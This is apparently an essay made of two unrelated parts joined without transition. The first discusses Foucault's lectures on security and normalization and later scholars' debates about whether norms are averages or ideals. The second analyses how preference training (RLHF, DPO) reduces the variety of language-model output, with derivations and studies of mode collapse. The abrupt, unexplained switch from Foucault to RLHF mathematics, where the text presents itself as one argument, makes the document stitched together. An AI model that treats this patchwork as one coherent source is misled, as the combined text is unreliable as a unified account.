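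In *Security, Territory, Population*, his 1978 lectures at the Collège de France, Foucault described a third model of power, which he called "security" and associated with smallpox. He introduced it with the example of theft. A legal system forbids theft and punishes thieves. Discipline adds surveillance of people who might steal and training to reform those who have. Under security, a government estimates how many thefts to expect, what they cost, and what preventing them would cost. It then tries to keep theft near the average it considers best for society, within "a bandwidth of the acceptable". It may tolerate some theft if eliminating it would cost more than it saved.

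Foucault applies this to smallpox in his lecture of 25 January 1978. According to the figures he cites, two in three newborns could expect to catch the disease, and the death rate was 1 in 7.782. From about 1720, doctors in Western Europe could inoculate people, which meant giving them a small infection to protect them from a serious one. Vaccination followed around 1800. Medical theory of the time could not explain why either method worked, but statistics showed that both did.

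Disciplinary measures against disease had treated each patient and kept the sick away from the healthy. Under the new approach, statisticians counted sick and healthy people together and calculated a normal rate of illness and death for the whole population. They then worked out separate rates by age, town and occupation. Some groups, particularly children under three, had much higher rates than others, and the aim became to bring those rates closer to the general one.

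As an example with invented numbers, suppose smallpox kills 20% of a town's 1,000 young children and 5% of its 4,000 older inhabitants. That makes 400 deaths, an overall rate of 8%. Inoculation then brings the children's rate down to 8%. Deaths fall to 280 and the overall rate to 5.6%, so the children have reached the old average but are still above the new one. This happens because the target is the population's own average, which falls as the children's rate falls. Foucault noted this effect himself.

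Foucault called this system "exactly the opposite" of discipline. An army starts from a model, such as the correct way to handle a rifle, and sorts soldiers into those who can match it and those who cannot. Public health officials start from the rates they observe and use the more favourable ones as a norm for the rest. Foucault suggested the word "normation" for what armies and schools do, and reserved "normalization in the strict sense" for the statistical kind. But Kelly finds that he used "normation" only twice, both times in this lecture. Most people who write about normalizing power still mean the kind found in schools and barracks.

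"Exactly the opposite" also overstates the difference. Mortality tables can show that young children die of smallpox more often than adults, but officials have to supply the judgement that fewer deaths are better. Foucault partly concedes this when he describes some distributions as "more normal" than others, then adds "or at any rate more favorable". Unlike a drill manual, though, the statistics provide evidence that a better rate is possible, since another group already has it.

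Foucault thought that security and discipline exist side by side, together with the law, in different proportions, and that security had not replaced discipline. For example, a government that wants fewer repeat offences has to watch, diagnose and classify released prisoners, which are all disciplinary techniques.

### What happens to the individual in a statistic?

Security deals mainly with groups. In 1760 the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli calculated the benefits of inoculation and argued that it would save society several thousand people. He concluded that, leaving aside the individual's point of view, rulers should always favour it. Parents could not easily ignore that point of view, because inoculation sometimes killed the child.

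Group statistics still apply to individuals, as risks. A two-year-old in a large town had a high risk of smallpox because of the group she belonged to, whatever else was true of her. Mader (2007), in *Foucault and Social Measure*, objects to this move from group to individual, using suicide as her example. A suicide rate expresses a relation between two groups, the people who killed themselves and the people who could have done so. Researchers and officials then treat each living person as though they carried a small portion of that rate. Mader thinks this changes the meaning of the word "suicide".

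Her objection works well against anyone who treats a rate as a trait of a person, but it is less convincing against people who use the rate to make a decision. A parent considering inoculation has no better information than what happened to similar children, and can use it without believing that the rate describes anything inside the child.

### How wide is normal?

A population's statistics do not determine how far from the average a person can be and still count as normal. Jürgen Link, a German literary scholar, made this question central to his theory of "normalism", which he first set out in a 1996 book. In *Zum Anteil des Normalismus an der Problematik von Selbstbestimmung und Eigenverantwortung*, Link (2006) distinguishes statistical normality from prescriptive norms backed by sanctions, which he calls "normativity" (not in Canguilhem's sense). For Link, what is normal can change from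 year to year, as people's behaviour does.

Link (2013) contrasts two attitudes to the normal range, "protonormalism" and "flexible normalism". In protonormalism, the range is narrow with rigid boundaries, and people outside it face stigma. Flexible normalism allows a wide range with gradual boundaries that can move. On a bell curve, a normal range of one standard deviation either side of the average excludes about 32% of people, while a range of two standard deviations excludes only about 5% of the same population. The curve has no gap or sudden drop where the normal obviously ends, so someone has to choose the boundary.

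Flexible normalism is easier to live with for anyone who was just outside the old boundary, but people are still measured even when a wide spread is tolerated. *Norms, Normality and Normalization* (Uecker and Göttsche, 2014), a collection of conference papers, includes an essay by Sarah Maaß on the television contest *Germany's Next Topmodel*. Judges and viewers continually observe and rank the contestants, who use the results to improve their chances. Maaß argues that competition, rather than particular gender norms or body shapes, defines what is normal on the show. That seems doubtful for a modelling contest, but the example still shows how people can face constant comparison even where nobody has set a fixed ideal for them to copy.

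### Is the norm an average or an ideal?

Scholars disagree about whether Foucault's norm is statistical. Mader holds that it is, relying mainly on the first volume of *The History of Sexuality* (1976), where Foucault writes that modern power "effects distributions around the norm". In her view, it "could not be clearer" that this norm is, or is based on, the average of a bell curve.

Mader's larger argument is that a law divides people into those who obey and those who do not, whereas a statistical distribution puts everyone on a single continuous line, where officials can compare any person with any other. Lawbreakers and law-abiding citizens then differ only in degree, so lawbreakers look correctable and law-abiding citizens look at risk. She also thinks that a norm gets its force by combining a description with a prescription, so critics who carefully separate the two may miss how the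 norm works in practice.

Kelly takes nearly the opposite view. He defines Foucault's norm as a model of perfection that guides action in some area of life. A rule, by contrast, forbids or requires something specific. A rule of grammar may forbid a double negative, while a model of good French gives a speaker something to aim at in every sentence. Kelly's best evidence is the 1978 lecture, in which Foucault says discipline begins by positing "an optimal model". He also points out that the volume Mader relies on never mentions an average and refers to statistics only once, pages away from any discussion of norms.

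If the norm is perfection, nobody fully meets it. Kelly gives the example of body temperature, which is rarely exactly 37°C. Doctors therefore work with a normal range, which he regards as a rule they have added to the norm. Because everyone falls short, he argues, those in authority always have a pretext for punishing someone, and people feel more and more abnormal as new norms appear. He also worries that calling norms statistical makes them look more scientific than they are.

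Kelly is more convincing about the disputed sentence. "Distributions" need not refer to a bell curve, since the École Militaire distributed its pupils among classes without calculating an average. But his definition is too narrow for *Discipline and Punish*, where Foucault says that the rule may function as a minimum, "as an average to be respected", or as an optimum to move toward. Kelly's definition covers only the optimum and Mader's only the average. Neither covers a minimum such as a pass mark, which most pupils in a class can fully meet.

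Švec (2012), in *Normativita života a společenská normalizace*, offers a way to resolve the dispute. He contrasts Foucault with Canguilhem, who argued that no statistical method can establish a norm of health or conduct. On Švec's reading, Foucault treats the merging of norm and average as a historical development whose effects a philosopher cannot undo by showing that the two concepts differ. When a teacher marks on a curve, the class average affects each pupil's grade whether or not it should. This reading fits the smallpox lecture well, and it means that the source of a norm has to be investigated in each institution.

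### Five tests for normalizing power

Foucault gave no checklist for normalization, and his examples vary. In *Discipline and Punish* he mentions the standardization of industrial products alongside schools and hospitals. Kelly warns against using industrial standards as a guide to what happens to people. Manufacturers agree on a bolt size mainly so that the parts will fit, and the exact size matters much less than the agreement. People, however, already have ways of living before anyone applies a norm to them, and they can resist it.

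The texts suggest five tests for normalization. A factory that measures its bolts and scraps the bad ones would pass the first three, so the last two matter most for distinguishing power over people from quality control.

1. A standard exists. It may be a minimum, an average or an ideal, and people may have set it in advance or derived it from data.
2. Somebody measures cases against the standard and ranks them. A vague expectation that nobody checks is not enough.
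3. Deviation has consequences, such as extra drill, a lower rank or exclusion. Rewards for coming closer count as well.
4. An institution knows individuals by their distance from the standard, as the teacher knows a pupil who is eight answers short. Smallpox statistics pass this test only weakly, because they describe a person through the average of a group.
5. People come to apply the standard to themselves. Švec regards this self-control as the main way in which norms shape behaviour. Foucault's best-known illustration is the Panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates can never tell whether a guard is watching and so learn to behave as if one always is.

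## Why would training on human preferences reduce variety?

Preference training makes high-scoring answers more likely. There are two mathematical reasons to expect this to reduce variety, even though many different answers to a prompt can score well. Training can make a model almost certain to give an answer that only a modest majority of raters preferred. If raters favour familiar text, training also exaggerates whatever the model already tended to say.

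### The objective and its solution

RLHF adjusts the model to maximize its average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here y is a complete answer to a prompt, π(y) is the probability that the model being trained gives that answer, and π_ref(y) is the probability that the reference model gives it. The reward model's score for y is r(y), and E[r(y)] is the average score of answers drawn from π. Developers choose β (beta), which sets how strongly training penalizes departures from the reference model.

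KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))

The divergence is zero when the two models agree. Suppose the reference model compares time to a river with probability 0.5, a thief with 0.3 and a weaver with 0.2. A model that always answered "river" would have a divergence of ln(1/0.5), or 0.69. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.069, so the change is worthwhile only if it raises the average reward by more than that.

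At the best possible distribution, shifting a little probability from one answer to another brings no gain. This requires r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) to have the same value for every answer, and rearranging gives the solution:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

The asterisk marks the optimum, and ∝ means "proportional to". The formula multiplies each reference probability by its exponential factor, and the results are then rescaled to sum to one. If the thief scores 0.2 more than each of the other two metaphors and β is 0.1, its factor is exp(2) times theirs, or about 7.4 times, and its probability rises from 0.30 to 0.76.

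GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, stress that equal increases in reward multiply the odds by equal factors, so small differences in score can produce very large differences in probability. Only the ratio r(y)/β matters, so the effect of a given β depends on the scale of the scores. In preference training, that scale comes from the raters' votes.

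### How a 60% majority becomes 98%

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that the probability p of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Solving for the gap in reward gives r(A) − r(B) = ln(p/(1−p)), where p/(1−p) is the odds that a rater prefers A. If 60% of raters prefer A, the odds are 1.5 and the gap is 0.41.

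Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, put this gap into the solution above. For two possible answers, the result is:

π*(A) / π*(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] × (p/(1−p))^(1/β)

Training multiplies the model's original odds of giving answer A rather than answer B by the raters' odds of preferring A raised to the power 1/β. Suppose the reference model gives both answers equally often and 60% of raters prefer A, so the raters' odds are 1.5. At β = 1, the trained model gives A 60% of the time, matching the raters. At β = 0.1, the odds are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, so the model gives A about 98% of the time.

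According to Slocum and colleagues, developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. DPO has the same optimum as RLHF, so the result applies to both. The table shows how often a perfectly trained model would give A, starting from equal odds.

| Raters preferring A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

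The result also depends on how often the reference model gave A, though at these settings a majority preference can easily outweigh that. If the reference model gave A only 20% of the time, a 60% majority for A at β = 0.1 would still raise it to 94%.

Slocum and colleagues extend the argument to style, suggesting that when a rater has no strong preference between two synonyms, training will settle on one of them nearly all the time. Their formula doesn't fully support this. If raters split exactly evenly, the odds are 1, and 1 to any power is still 1, so the model keeps its original mixture. One synonym disappears only if raters lean slightly toward the other and β is very small, as in the top right cell of the table.

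Amplifying the majority is sometimes useful. If 80% of raters prefer the correct answer to a factual question, users don't want the model to give the wrong one 20% of the time. Slocum and colleagues trained on a dataset in which raters disagreed 37% of the time, and they note that much of this disagreement is probably random error. Where it is, a low β works like a majority vote that cancels individual mistakes.

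The same arithmetic looks worse for questions of opinion. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and job training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. The effective number of answers in this population is 3.2. Under their version of the formula for many answers, a model that started with all four equally likely would choose a higher minimum wage more than 99.99% of the time at β = 0.1, so its effective number of answers would be almost exactly 1.

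### What a single score hides

Chaudhari and colleagues point out that RLHF assumes a single human reward function underlies all the feedback. When developers pool many raters' judgments into one score per answer, they lose the information about who disagreed and how strongly.

Suppose two groups of 100 raters compare a blunt answer with a gentle one. In the first group, everyone finds the answers nearly equal and would pick the blunt one six times in ten. In the second, 60 people strongly want bluntness and 40 strongly dislike it. Both groups split 60 to 40, so both produce a reward gap of 0.41 and a model that is blunt 98% of the time at β = 0.1. This does little harm to the first group, but 40 people in the second almost never get the kind of answer they want.

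When there are more than two possible answers, training may amplify one that is not the majority's favourite. Slocum and colleagues cite work by Siththaranjan and others that analyses reward learning as a Borda count, a voting rule in which each rater gives an answer one point for every other answer they rank below it.

Suppose 51 raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and 49 rank them B, C, A. If each rater compares every pair once, B wins 149 comparisons, A wins 102 and C wins 49. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these choices scores B about 0.71 above A. If the language model starts out equally likely to give each answer, then after training with β = 0.1 it would give B about 99.9% of the time, although 51% of the raters like A best.

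The many-answer formula used for the survey assumes that rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model, an extension of Bradley–Terry in which one score per answer explains everyone's choices. Raters like these violate that assumption. Slocum and colleagues state the assumption, but populations divided into camps are unlikely to satisfy it, and a fair range of answers matters most for them. "Majority amplification" is therefore an exact description when there are two answers but only a rough one when there are more. The answer with the highest pooled score gains the most from training, and it may be a compromise that few people would have chosen first.

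### What happens when raters prefer familiar text

Raters might consider a river, a thief and a weaver equally good metaphors for time and still lean toward the one they have heard most often. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and consider it a central cause of reduced variety. They cite psychological research showing that people tend to like things they have encountered before and to judge text that is easy to process as more truthful and better written.

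*Verbalized Sampling* represents the bias by splitting the reward into two parts:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α · ln π_ref(y)

The first part, r_true(y), is the answer's real quality. The second is a bonus for familiarity, scaled by α (alpha). The paper uses the probability a base model gives the answer as a proxy for familiarity. It also includes an error term, but this is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels out.

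Putting this reward into the solution gives exp(r(y)/β) = exp(r_true(y)/β) × π_ref(y)^(α/β). The familiarity bonus has become another copy of the reference probability, raised to a power. Combining it with the copy already in the formula gives:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β)

When all the answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for each and cancels. The trained model's probability for each answer is then the reference model's probability raised to the power 1 + α/β, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

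If α is 0.2 and β is 0.1, the power is 3. Cubing the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gives 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, which rescale to about 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. The effective number of answers falls from 2.8 to 1.9, even though nobody considers the river a better metaphor. For one-token answers like these, this is the same as sampling from the reference model at a temperature of one third.

Typicality bias, the raters' preference for the familiar, always favours answers that were already common, whereas a majority of raters can rank a rare answer first. The bias comes from the data, so even a perfect reward model and perfect optimization would reproduce it. Hiring more raters would not help if they shared the same preference.

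### How Zhang and colleagues measured the bias

To test for typicality bias, Zhang and colleagues had to separate familiarity from quality. They used HelpSteer, a dataset in which each answer has separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and checked whether raters tended to give the higher helpfulness rating to the answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability.

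Raters did tend to find the more familiar answer more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B to measure familiarity and 0.65 using GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. For each standard deviation by which one answer was more familiar than the other, its odds of being rated more helpful rose by 42% to 47%. Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting statistically for correctness lowered the estimates to 0.46 and 0.49.

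A separate experiment tested five smaller base models on 2,500 pairs of answers from each of four preference datasets. The models gave the preferred answer a higher probability in roughly 52% to 62% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. This is weaker evidence because the experiment did not match the answers for quality at all. GPT-4 supplied the preferences in one of the datasets, and another mixed several sources. On the dataset of human judgments about summaries, the figure was only 52% to 56%.

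Even the HelpSteer comparison controls only for correctness. Two answers can be equally correct while one is rambling or badly organized, and a base model will often assign the worse one a lower probability. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) notes that text sampled to be improbable is often defective, and cites earlier work in which quality fell at both ends of the probability range. Some of the measured α may therefore reflect a reasonable preference for competent writing. The dataset also has few of the ties that the theory is about, where several creative answers are equally good in every respect.

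The measured α also can't be put directly into the formula, because the derivation uses the logarithm of the probability of the whole answer, while the measurement used the average per token. For a one-token answer these are the same, and an α of 0.57 at β = 0.1 would give a power of 6.7. For an answer of 100 tokens, the average is a hundredth of the total, so the equivalent α is 0.0057 and the power is only 1.06.

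Despite that small power, a mild preference for familiar text could matter a great deal. Putting the measured odds of 1.42 into the two-answer formula with β = 0.1 raises them to the tenth power, so an answer one standard deviation more familiar than its rival would have its odds multiplied by about 33. This calculation assumes that the reward model learned the bias accurately and that the measured effect was entirely bias. The size of the effect on any actual model remains uncertain.

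### Must training end in only a few answers?

GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum can give high probability to several good answers at once. Whether it does depends on the rewards, the reference model and β. Their analysis is more qualified than their paper's title, which suggests that training on human preferences must reduce variety.

In one simulation, two good answers had rewards of 1.0 and 0.75, and the reference model was about 6.7 times as likely to give the lower-scoring one. When β is about 0.13, the higher reward exactly offsets the reference model's preference, and the trained model is equally likely to give either answer. At β = 0.15 it slightly favours the lower-scoring answer, and at 0.10 it slightly favours the higher-scoring one. At β = 0.01 the higher-scoring answer is about ten billion times as likely as the other. A developer would need to choose β fairly precisely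 to keep both answers, and a value that balanced this pair would generally fail to balance another.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion from the same formula. It proves that the optimum gives a nonzero probability to every answer that the reference model could give, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. The proof is correct, but an answer's probability could be nonzero and still be as low as one in a million, in which case hardly any user would ever see it.

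Researchers also disagree about which part of the objective is responsible. Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss to the KL penalty. This seems odd at first, since without any penalty the best strategy is to give only the highest-scoring answer. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accordingly locates the pressure in the goal of maximizing average reward, which the penalty merely opposes. The two accounts are easier to reconcile once the penalty is split into its parts:

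−KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π) + Σ π(y) ln π_ref(y)

The first term is the entropy of the trained model's answers and rewards variety. The second rewards answers that are probable under the reference model. Since β multiplies both, a developer who raises it to get more variety also ties the model more closely to the reference model. Slocum and colleagues object to this coupling and propose giving each term its own weight, though the pressure toward a single answer still comes from the reward.

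The type of divergence used as the penalty may also reduce variety. The usual penalty, called the reverse KL divergence, averages over the trained model's answers, so dropping an answer altogether increases it relatively little. The forward KL divergence averages over the reference model's answers, so dropping any of them increases it a lot. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have focused on the reverse version and largely neglected alternatives that might prevent a loss of variety. GX-Chen and colleagues argue, in effect, that the strength of the penalty and the size of the rewards matter more than the type of penalty.

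The example with a 60% majority partly supports both sides, because changing the divergence slows the narrowing considerably but does not stop it. GX-Chen and colleagues also derive the optimum for the forward penalty. At β = 0.1, it gives the majority's answer 89% of the time, compared with 98% for the reverse penalty, and the minority's answer is over six times as common as under the reverse penalty. At β = 0.01, however, the majority's answer reaches 99% even with the forward penalty.

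When several answers earn the same reward, the formula predicts that their relative odds won't change. This is common in mathematics training, where a program scores every correct solution 1 and every wrong one 0. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a cause of collapse, because a correct but unusual solution never becomes more likely relative to a common one. More accurately, training preserves an imbalance that the reference model already had.

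Even that prediction assumes that the network can represent the ideal distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when it cannot, a small β favours narrow models over varied ones. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a reference model answers correctly half the time and gives each of ten correct solutions equally often. The ideal trained model would still give all ten equally often but make no mistakes.

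Suppose further that the network can reach only two alternatives. One gives all ten solutions but is wrong 5% of the time, and the other always gives the same correct solution. The first diverges from the reference model by 0.49 and the second by 3.00. At β = 0.1 the varied model has the higher total, at 0.90 against 0.70. At β = 0.01 the narrow model does, at 0.97 against 0.95, because the small gain in accuracy now outweighs the loss of the other nine solutions. The paper offers this mechanism as a qualitative prediction, so it doesn't establish how often real networks face such a choice.

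### Where real training departs from the formulas

The derivations describe the end point of perfect training, and actual models stop well short of it. Slocum and colleagues trained a model with DPO at β = 0.1 for 5,000 steps and asked it for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close family member. Both examples they print feature a Dr. Amelia caring for her father, who is going into a nursing home in one and makes a miraculous recovery in the other. The stories are obviously repetitive, but the model is still clearly far from giving one answer 99.9999% of the time.

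Stopping training early usually leaves the model between the reference model and the optimum, with more variety than the formulas predict. Other imperfections can reduce variety further. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from answers it has sampled, so a good answer that never comes up is never rewarded. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) found that one model lost considerable variety on school mathematics problems while training on rewards for correct solutions. The paper attributes this to probability building up on the most common correct strategy, which the formula for equal rewards would not predict.

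The reward model also introduces errors. The two-answer result assumes that it learns the raters' odds exactly, but no dataset contains enough votes on every possible pair of answers. The reward model estimates most scores from loosely similar examples, and Chaudhari and colleagues warn that it can assign wrong values to text unlike anything in its training data. At β = 0.1, an error of only 0.2 in the gap between two answers' scores changes the odds between those answers by a factor of 7.4. The language model could therefore narrow toward an answer that no majority of raters prefers.

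Supervised fine-tuning may also have narrowed the output, and the formulas start from whatever variety is left. Suppose fine-tuning has reduced the probability of the weaver metaphor to 0.002, while the river metaphor has a probability of 0.5. At β = 0.1, about 63% of raters would have to prefer the weaver for the two to become equally likely. If raters find them equally good, the weaver remains 250 times less likely than the river.

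This also complicates the theory of typicality bias. *Verbalized Sampling* uses a base model to measure familiarity and treats the same model as the starting point of training. If training starts from a fine-tuned model instead, the two copies of π_ref in the derivation are different distributions. The bias would still favour familiar answers, but the result would only approximately be one distribution raised to the power 1 + α/β.

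Evidence is mixed on which stage of training reduces variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* compared two related models, Think and Instruct, trained in the same three stages. Instruct lost most of its variety during DPO, as the theory would suggest. Think lost most of it during supervised fine-tuning, before any training on preference pairs, so DPO had little left to remove.

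## How much variety does a single model lose?

Researchers have followed a few open models through every stage of training. Training removed about 37% to 66% of these models' measured variety, depending on the model and the measure. Supervised fine-tuning removed more than preference training did. Some of the lost variety, such as wrong answers, was of little use.

These figures depend heavily on which earlier version of the model is used for comparison. A comparison with the base model measures the combined effect of all training stages, while a comparison with the version that has had only supervised fine-tuning isolates the effect of later training but misses any variety lost earlier.

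### The first comparisons

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared RLHF with supervised fine-tuning. They drew 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers varied in wording, meaning and logic (whether they implied or contradicted one another). RLHF produced clearly less varied answers. Answers to different prompts also became more alike, so the model was developing a general style as well as favouring particular answers. However, the RLHF models performed better on prompts unlike those in their training data.

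In the same year, Santurkar and colleagues found that after preference training, models' answers to survey questions collapsed onto one option. The majority formula predicts this when β is small. But a survey supplies the options, so the result doesn't show how many ideas a model would come up with by itself.

Later studies compared other kinds of variety. Murthy and colleagues reported that alignment, a general name for further training of a base model, reduces conceptual diversity. West and Potts (2025) reported that base models beat aligned ones at randomness and creativity. Randomness is a particularly useful test because, when a user asks for a random number from 1 to 10, no answer is better than another. A model that keeps giving 7 has therefore lost variety without gaining quality.

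### What RLHF removes after fine-tuning

In *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured four small models after supervised fine-tuning and again after RLHF. They trained each model on two datasets, one for summarizing text and one for following general instructions. They drew ten answers to each of 2,000 prompts at temperature 1.0. The table shows the average embedding similarity between answers to the same prompt, where a higher number means less variety.

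| Model | Summaries, before RLHF | Summaries, after | Instructions, before RLHF | Instructions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.77 |

Similarity rose in all eight comparisons. Subtracting each similarity from 1 gives the average distance between answers. RLHF removed between 23% and 47% of the distance that remained after fine-tuning. The largest loss was in Gemma 7B's summaries.

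Measures of wording mostly changed in the same direction as measures of meaning. The one exception was Gemma 7B when it followed general instructions. Its share of distinct phrases rose slightly, from 0.21 to 0.23, while its answers became more alike in meaning.

When Sun and colleagues raised the penalty β for Gemma 2B from 0.05 to 0.075, the model kept more variety but earned lower reward scores, the trade-off the formulas predict. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) likewise found that RLHF reduced variety in most of its tests on Llama and Qwen models. Both papers use ordinary RLHF as the baseline for their own remedy, so the researchers had little reason to tune that baseline for variety. The finding that RLHF reduces variety is well supported, but the reduction could be smaller in a carefully tuned system.

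The loss also appears in much larger models. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance studied models of roughly 25 billion and 150 billion parameters. They observed that the entropy of responses fell continuously during RLHF, and came to regard this as a major obstacle to improving the models with more training. Their rewards combined comparisons between answers with automatic checks of mathematics and code, so the fall can't be attributed to preferences alone.

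Shen and colleagues also found that RLHF did only about as well as drawing five answers from the fine-tuned model and keeping the one that the reward model scored highest. Choosing the best of five can narrow the output a great deal. If a fine-tuned model gives one kind of answer 20% of the time, and the reward model always scores that kind highest, the selected answer will be of that kind 67% of the time, because the chance that all five draws miss it is 0.8 to the fifth power, or 33%. Similar performance doesn't prove that RLHF changes the distribution in the same way.

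### Narrowing without preference data

Supervised fine-tuning can narrow a model's output even without preference training. In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) fine-tuned six models on Alpaca, a widely used set of instructions and example answers. They measured variety with Self-BLEU on a scale from 0 to 100, where a higher score means answers share more phrases.

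On short writing tasks, OLMo 2 13B's overlap score rose from 13.9 to 45.0. The other five models' scores also rose sharply, to between 35.9 and 46.6. On short stories, the scores of five of the six models roughly doubled. OLMo 2's score rose from 12.3 to 24.5, while its quality rating from a language model judge rose from 3.7 to 4.8 out of 5.

The sixth model, Qwen 3 8B, became slightly more varied on stories, with overlap falling from 24.9 to 22.3. Its developer had already trained it beyond the base stage, and it repeatedly began reasoning step by step without being instructed to, so it started with about twice as much overlap as the others. Any comparison may mislead if the supposed base model has already had some later training.

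Klypa and Cherednichenko propose two causes. When fine-tuned on a small set of examples, the model learns the common patterns and can neglect the rare ones. It also forgets some of what it learned from the much larger base collection. To test this, they changed the formula that fine-tuning minimizes. Giving more weight to rare examples lowered OLMo 2's repetition score on short writing tasks from 45.0 to 29.0, and a version designed to limit forgetting lowered it to 27.0. The judge's quality rating barely changed, from 4.3 to 4.2 and 4.1 respectively, so much of the extra repetition was apparently unnecessary for writing good answers.

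A model can also lose more variety as it receives more fine-tuning. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) compared three versions of a model that had received progressively more fine-tuning for mathematics. The entropy of the next token fell from 0.281 to 0.184 and then to 0.024. The most fine-tuned version put nearly all its probability on a single token at each step.

Useful variety did not always fall with token entropy. The paper also compared how often the model solved a problem in one attempt with how often it solved it at least once in several attempts. A large gap means that the attempts differ in ways that help. Between the first two versions, token entropy fell by about a third, but the gap grew from 13.7 to 15.3 percentage points. The gap then shrank to 11.2 points. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) similarly distinguishes variety in the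 next token from variety in finished answers, and reports that supervised and reward-based training affect the two differently.

Reinforcement learning can also narrow a model's output when the reward comes from an answer-checking program instead of a rater. In *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 base model this way on mathematics problems. They drew 32 solutions to each of 300 training problems at several points over 200 training steps. Variety in wording, logic and meaning fell steadily under both of the training algorithms they used.

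Most problems ended with two to four recurring patterns of reasoning, not a single method. The narrowing was stronger on problems the model had trained on. About 45% of those had at most two patterns left, compared with 22% of new problems. This suggests that the narrowing comes partly from familiarity with particular questions, but it also occurs on questions the model has never seen.

### Was the lost variety worth keeping?

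All of these measurements count useless answers as variety. If a base model answers the same question once with a sensible paragraph, once with a block of code and once with a list of unrelated questions, the three answers are very different, but only the first is useful. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that much of the apparent loss occurs because training removes unhelpful answers. They say that training also merges several short answers into one long answer that covers the same points.

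They compared the 7-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2 with its chat version on 434 controversial questions and 50 open-ended ones, drawing five answers to each. They measured the overlap between the sets of words in two answers. On the controversial questions, overlap rose from 0.17 for the base version to 0.36 for the chat version. The average length of an answer also rose, from 37 words to 412, and helpfulness on a five-point scale rose from 2.21 to 4.78, so the higher overlap may not mean a serious loss of variety.

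Lake and colleagues then looked for good material that the chat model had dropped. They used GPT-4 to rate how much of each base answer a chat answer covered and how helpful the base answer was. Base answers with new content were mostly unhelpful, and the helpful ones tended to repeat what the chat model had given. Lake and colleagues also sorted the answers to the controversial questions by the position taken. The base model usually answered yes or no, while the chat model much more often presented both sides.

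They describe this as a move from distributional to Overton pluralism. A model has distributional pluralism if its repeated answers express different views, and Overton pluralism if a single answer sets out the range of reasonable views. A user who asks only once is better off with Overton pluralism.

As a control, they also put three worked examples in front of each question, which made the base model behave much more like an assistant. On the open-ended questions, this alone raised the overlap from 0.11 to 0.24, compared with 0.34 for the chat model. More than half of the difference between the base and chat models therefore came from the prompt alone. On the controversial questions, the share was about a third. Comparing the two models without this control can seriously overstate the effect of training.

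One weakness of this argument is that GPT-4 had also gone through preference training, probably toward a similar standard of helpfulness as the chat model, so it may undervalue unusual answers for the same reason. Another is that merging works only for certain requests. Five tips on time management fit into one answer, but a user who asks for one metaphor about time gets only one, and a short story can't have five different plots. And if the model always presents both sides, users never get an answer that argues for one of them.

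Later work supports the quality half of the explanation, though how much varies greatly between tasks. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* tested it on six tasks with answers that a program can check, comparing the variety among all of a model's answers with the variety among only the correct ones. For example, if training lowered the average distance between all answers by 0.20 and between correct answers by 0.10, half of the loss would be genuine narrowing and the other half would come from making fewer mistakes.

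Genuine narrowing made up less than 10% of the lost variety on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 38% on another programming set. The share was 57% to 64% on mathematics and 83% on IFEval, which checks whether an answer follows instructions about its format. The high share on IFEval makes sense because a format rule leaves the content of an answer almost entirely open, so removing the answers that break the rule removes little of the variety.

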